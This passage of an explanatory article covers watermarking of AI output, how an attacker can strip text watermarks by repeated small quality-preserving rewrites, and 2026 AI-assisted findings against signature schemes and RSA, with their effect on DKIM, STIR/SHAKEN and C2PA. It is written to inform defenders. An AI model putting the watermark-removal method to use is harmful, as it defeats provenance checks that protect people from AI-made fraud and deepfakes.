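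Suppose that half of the vocabulary is green and that the model picks green words 70% of the time. In a text of *n* words, ordinary writing would contain about *n*/2 green words, with a standard deviation of (√*n*)/2.

| Text | Green words | Chance of that many in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words, marked | 14 | 6% |
| 200 words, marked | 140 | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| 200 words, marked, then partly rewritten | 120 | 0.3% |

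This method needs more text than a one-line phishing message provides, though a student essay is long enough. The model also needs some choice of words to leave a mark, and it has none when it names the capital of France.

Google's SynthID uses a more elaborate version for text. The model draws several candidates for the next word, which then compete in a series of knockout rounds decided by scores computed from the key. In 2024 Google's researchers published a test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, in which users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. For images, one neural network makes pixel changes too small for people to notice, and a second network can detect them. Google had marked more than 10 billion pieces of content by May 2025.

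Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that machines can detect it as artificial, with an exception for tools that only assist with ordinary editing. People and organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. The duty to mark output has applied to newly released systems since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission had proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Fraudsters are unlikely to label their own work, so the law mostly affects companies whose tools they might use.

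#### Why a determined attacker can remove them

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions. A watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without making the content noticeably worse. They assume that the attacker has two tools:

- a way to check whether a version is still a good answer to the original request
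- a way to make small random changes that often preserve the quality, and that can lead from one good answer to almost any other in a reasonable number of steps.

The attacker makes a small change, keeps it if the quality is still good, and repeats. After enough steps, the text is close to a random pick from all the good answers, regardless of where it started. If the detector rarely flags text written without the key, then for a typical key it can flag only a small share of all good answers. It therefore very likely won't flag the attacker's text.

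An attacker can remove a text watermark by using a model to alter the text, without knowing how the watermark works or having access to the detector. That model can be weaker than the one that wrote the text. Zhang and colleagues removed three published text watermarks this way with only a slight loss of quality.

The second assumption is the doubtful one. A long technical document may have so many interdependent parts that small random changes rarely preserve its quality, and getting from one good version to another this way could take too long. The assumption looks safe for a phishing email, because the email is short, it has thousands of acceptable versions, and the fraudster doesn't need the best one.

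A forger can easily avoid a watermark by running an openly available model that doesn't add one, so the lack of a watermark is little evidence that something was made without AI. Finding one is good evidence that AI made or edited something, but it can still mislead, because someone could run a genuine photograph through an AI editor to add the watermark and then dismiss the photograph as fake.

### New doubts about the cryptography

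Signatures seemed much safer than watermarks from this kind of attack, but in 2026 AI began to find weaknesses in the mathematics behind some signature schemes.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported the first in July. Researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers and proposed as a US standard. Experts had examined the scheme for two years. Its designers withdrew HAWK the next day, and no working product depended on it. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that this kind of result is easy to verify because anyone can run the code on a weaker version of the scheme and recover keys within hours.

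In September the record for factoring RSA numbers rose several times. Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260, apparently without help from AI, according to Scientific American. On 19 September Stephen Weis used Claude to factor RSA-896 with an existing method, and published the two factors in Weis (2026), *RSA-896*. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

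*Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these records, estimates that a 2,048-bit key would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896, or on the order of a trillion GPU-years. DKIM also permits shorter keys, though its rules have required at least 1,024 bits since 2018 and recommend 2,048.

| Key length | Work compared with RSA-896 | GPU-years at the same efficiency |
|---|---|---|
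| 896 bits | 1 | 30 |
| 1,024 bits | About 30 times | About 900 |
| 2,048 bits | About 35 billion times | About 1 trillion |

The 1,024-bit row is a rough estimate from the standard formula for the same factoring method, because larger numbers also need more memory and faster connections between machines. At $2 per GPU-hour, 900 GPU-years would cost about $16 million. An ordinary fraudster would register a look-alike domain instead. A government might pay that much to send email that passes every check as coming from a particular ministry or bank, but the work would take about ten months with as many GPUs as the RSA-896 run used. A domain owner could defeat the attack by replacing a 1,024-bit key every few months or by moving to 2,048 bits.

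Short keys have failed before. In 2012 the mathematician Zachary Harris noticed that Google was signing its mail with a 512-bit key. He factored it in about three days for around $75 of rented computing time and sent one of Google's founders an email that appeared to come from the other. Google soon switched to a 2,048-bit key.

#### The December 2026 warnings

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency mentioned recent discoveries by AI companies but did not name the affected algorithms.

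Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that the problem lies with 256-bit elliptic curves, a family of methods that give short keys and signatures. The advisory tells operators to look for these curves in their systems but accepts RSA with 3,072-bit keys and the larger curve P-384 as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified the same RSA and P-384 options. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin takes the continued approval of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring (*The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms*, SMBlog, 2026).

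Others have been more cautious about RSA. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who had received a briefing and told people to assume that the warning covers both RSA and elliptic curves. According to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), Google's Chrome browser plans to stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on the 256-bit curve P-256 from 15 March 2027. Hurst's objection explains the advisory's wording well enough, but not why Chrome would act against one curve, so Valsorda's reading seems more likely.

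Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name any algorithm. It says the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST. Both companies are moving their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

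If the weakness does lie in 256-bit elliptic curves, the systems that authenticate messages and media are not equally exposed.

| System | What it relies on | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | A published list of computers, with no signature | None directly |
| DKIM, usual form | RSA | None known at 2,048 bits; 1,024 bits is getting weak |
| DKIM, optional newer form | Ed25519, a 256-bit curve | Possibly weakened |
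| STIR/SHAKEN | P-256 | Possibly weakened |
| C2PA | A choice of methods, including P-256 and RSA | Depends on the maker's choice |
| Watermarks | A secret key that the detector also holds | None known |

The oldest of these signature methods currently looks the safest. Telephone companies are in a worse position because STIR/SHAKEN requires signatures based on the P-256 elliptic curve, though a scammer who can buy a real number for a few dollars has little reason to try to forge one.

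An email signature only needs to hold for the minutes or days until the receiver checks it, so a weakness discovered next year does no harm to mail delivered today. A signed photograph may have to serve as evidence decades later. If someone can forge a camera's signature by then, they could produce a false picture with a 2026 date, and a genuine picture would no longer stand out from it unless an independent service had recorded the genuine picture's hash when it was taken.

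Replacing a weak algorithm also takes far longer than retraining a filter. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the US government had already moved its deadline for completing the switch from 2035 to 2030. Email has the added problem that post-quantum signatures and keys are large. The smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature method, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 256 for a 2,048-bit RSA key. Its public key is 1,312 bytes, which is awkward to publish in a directory designed for short answers.
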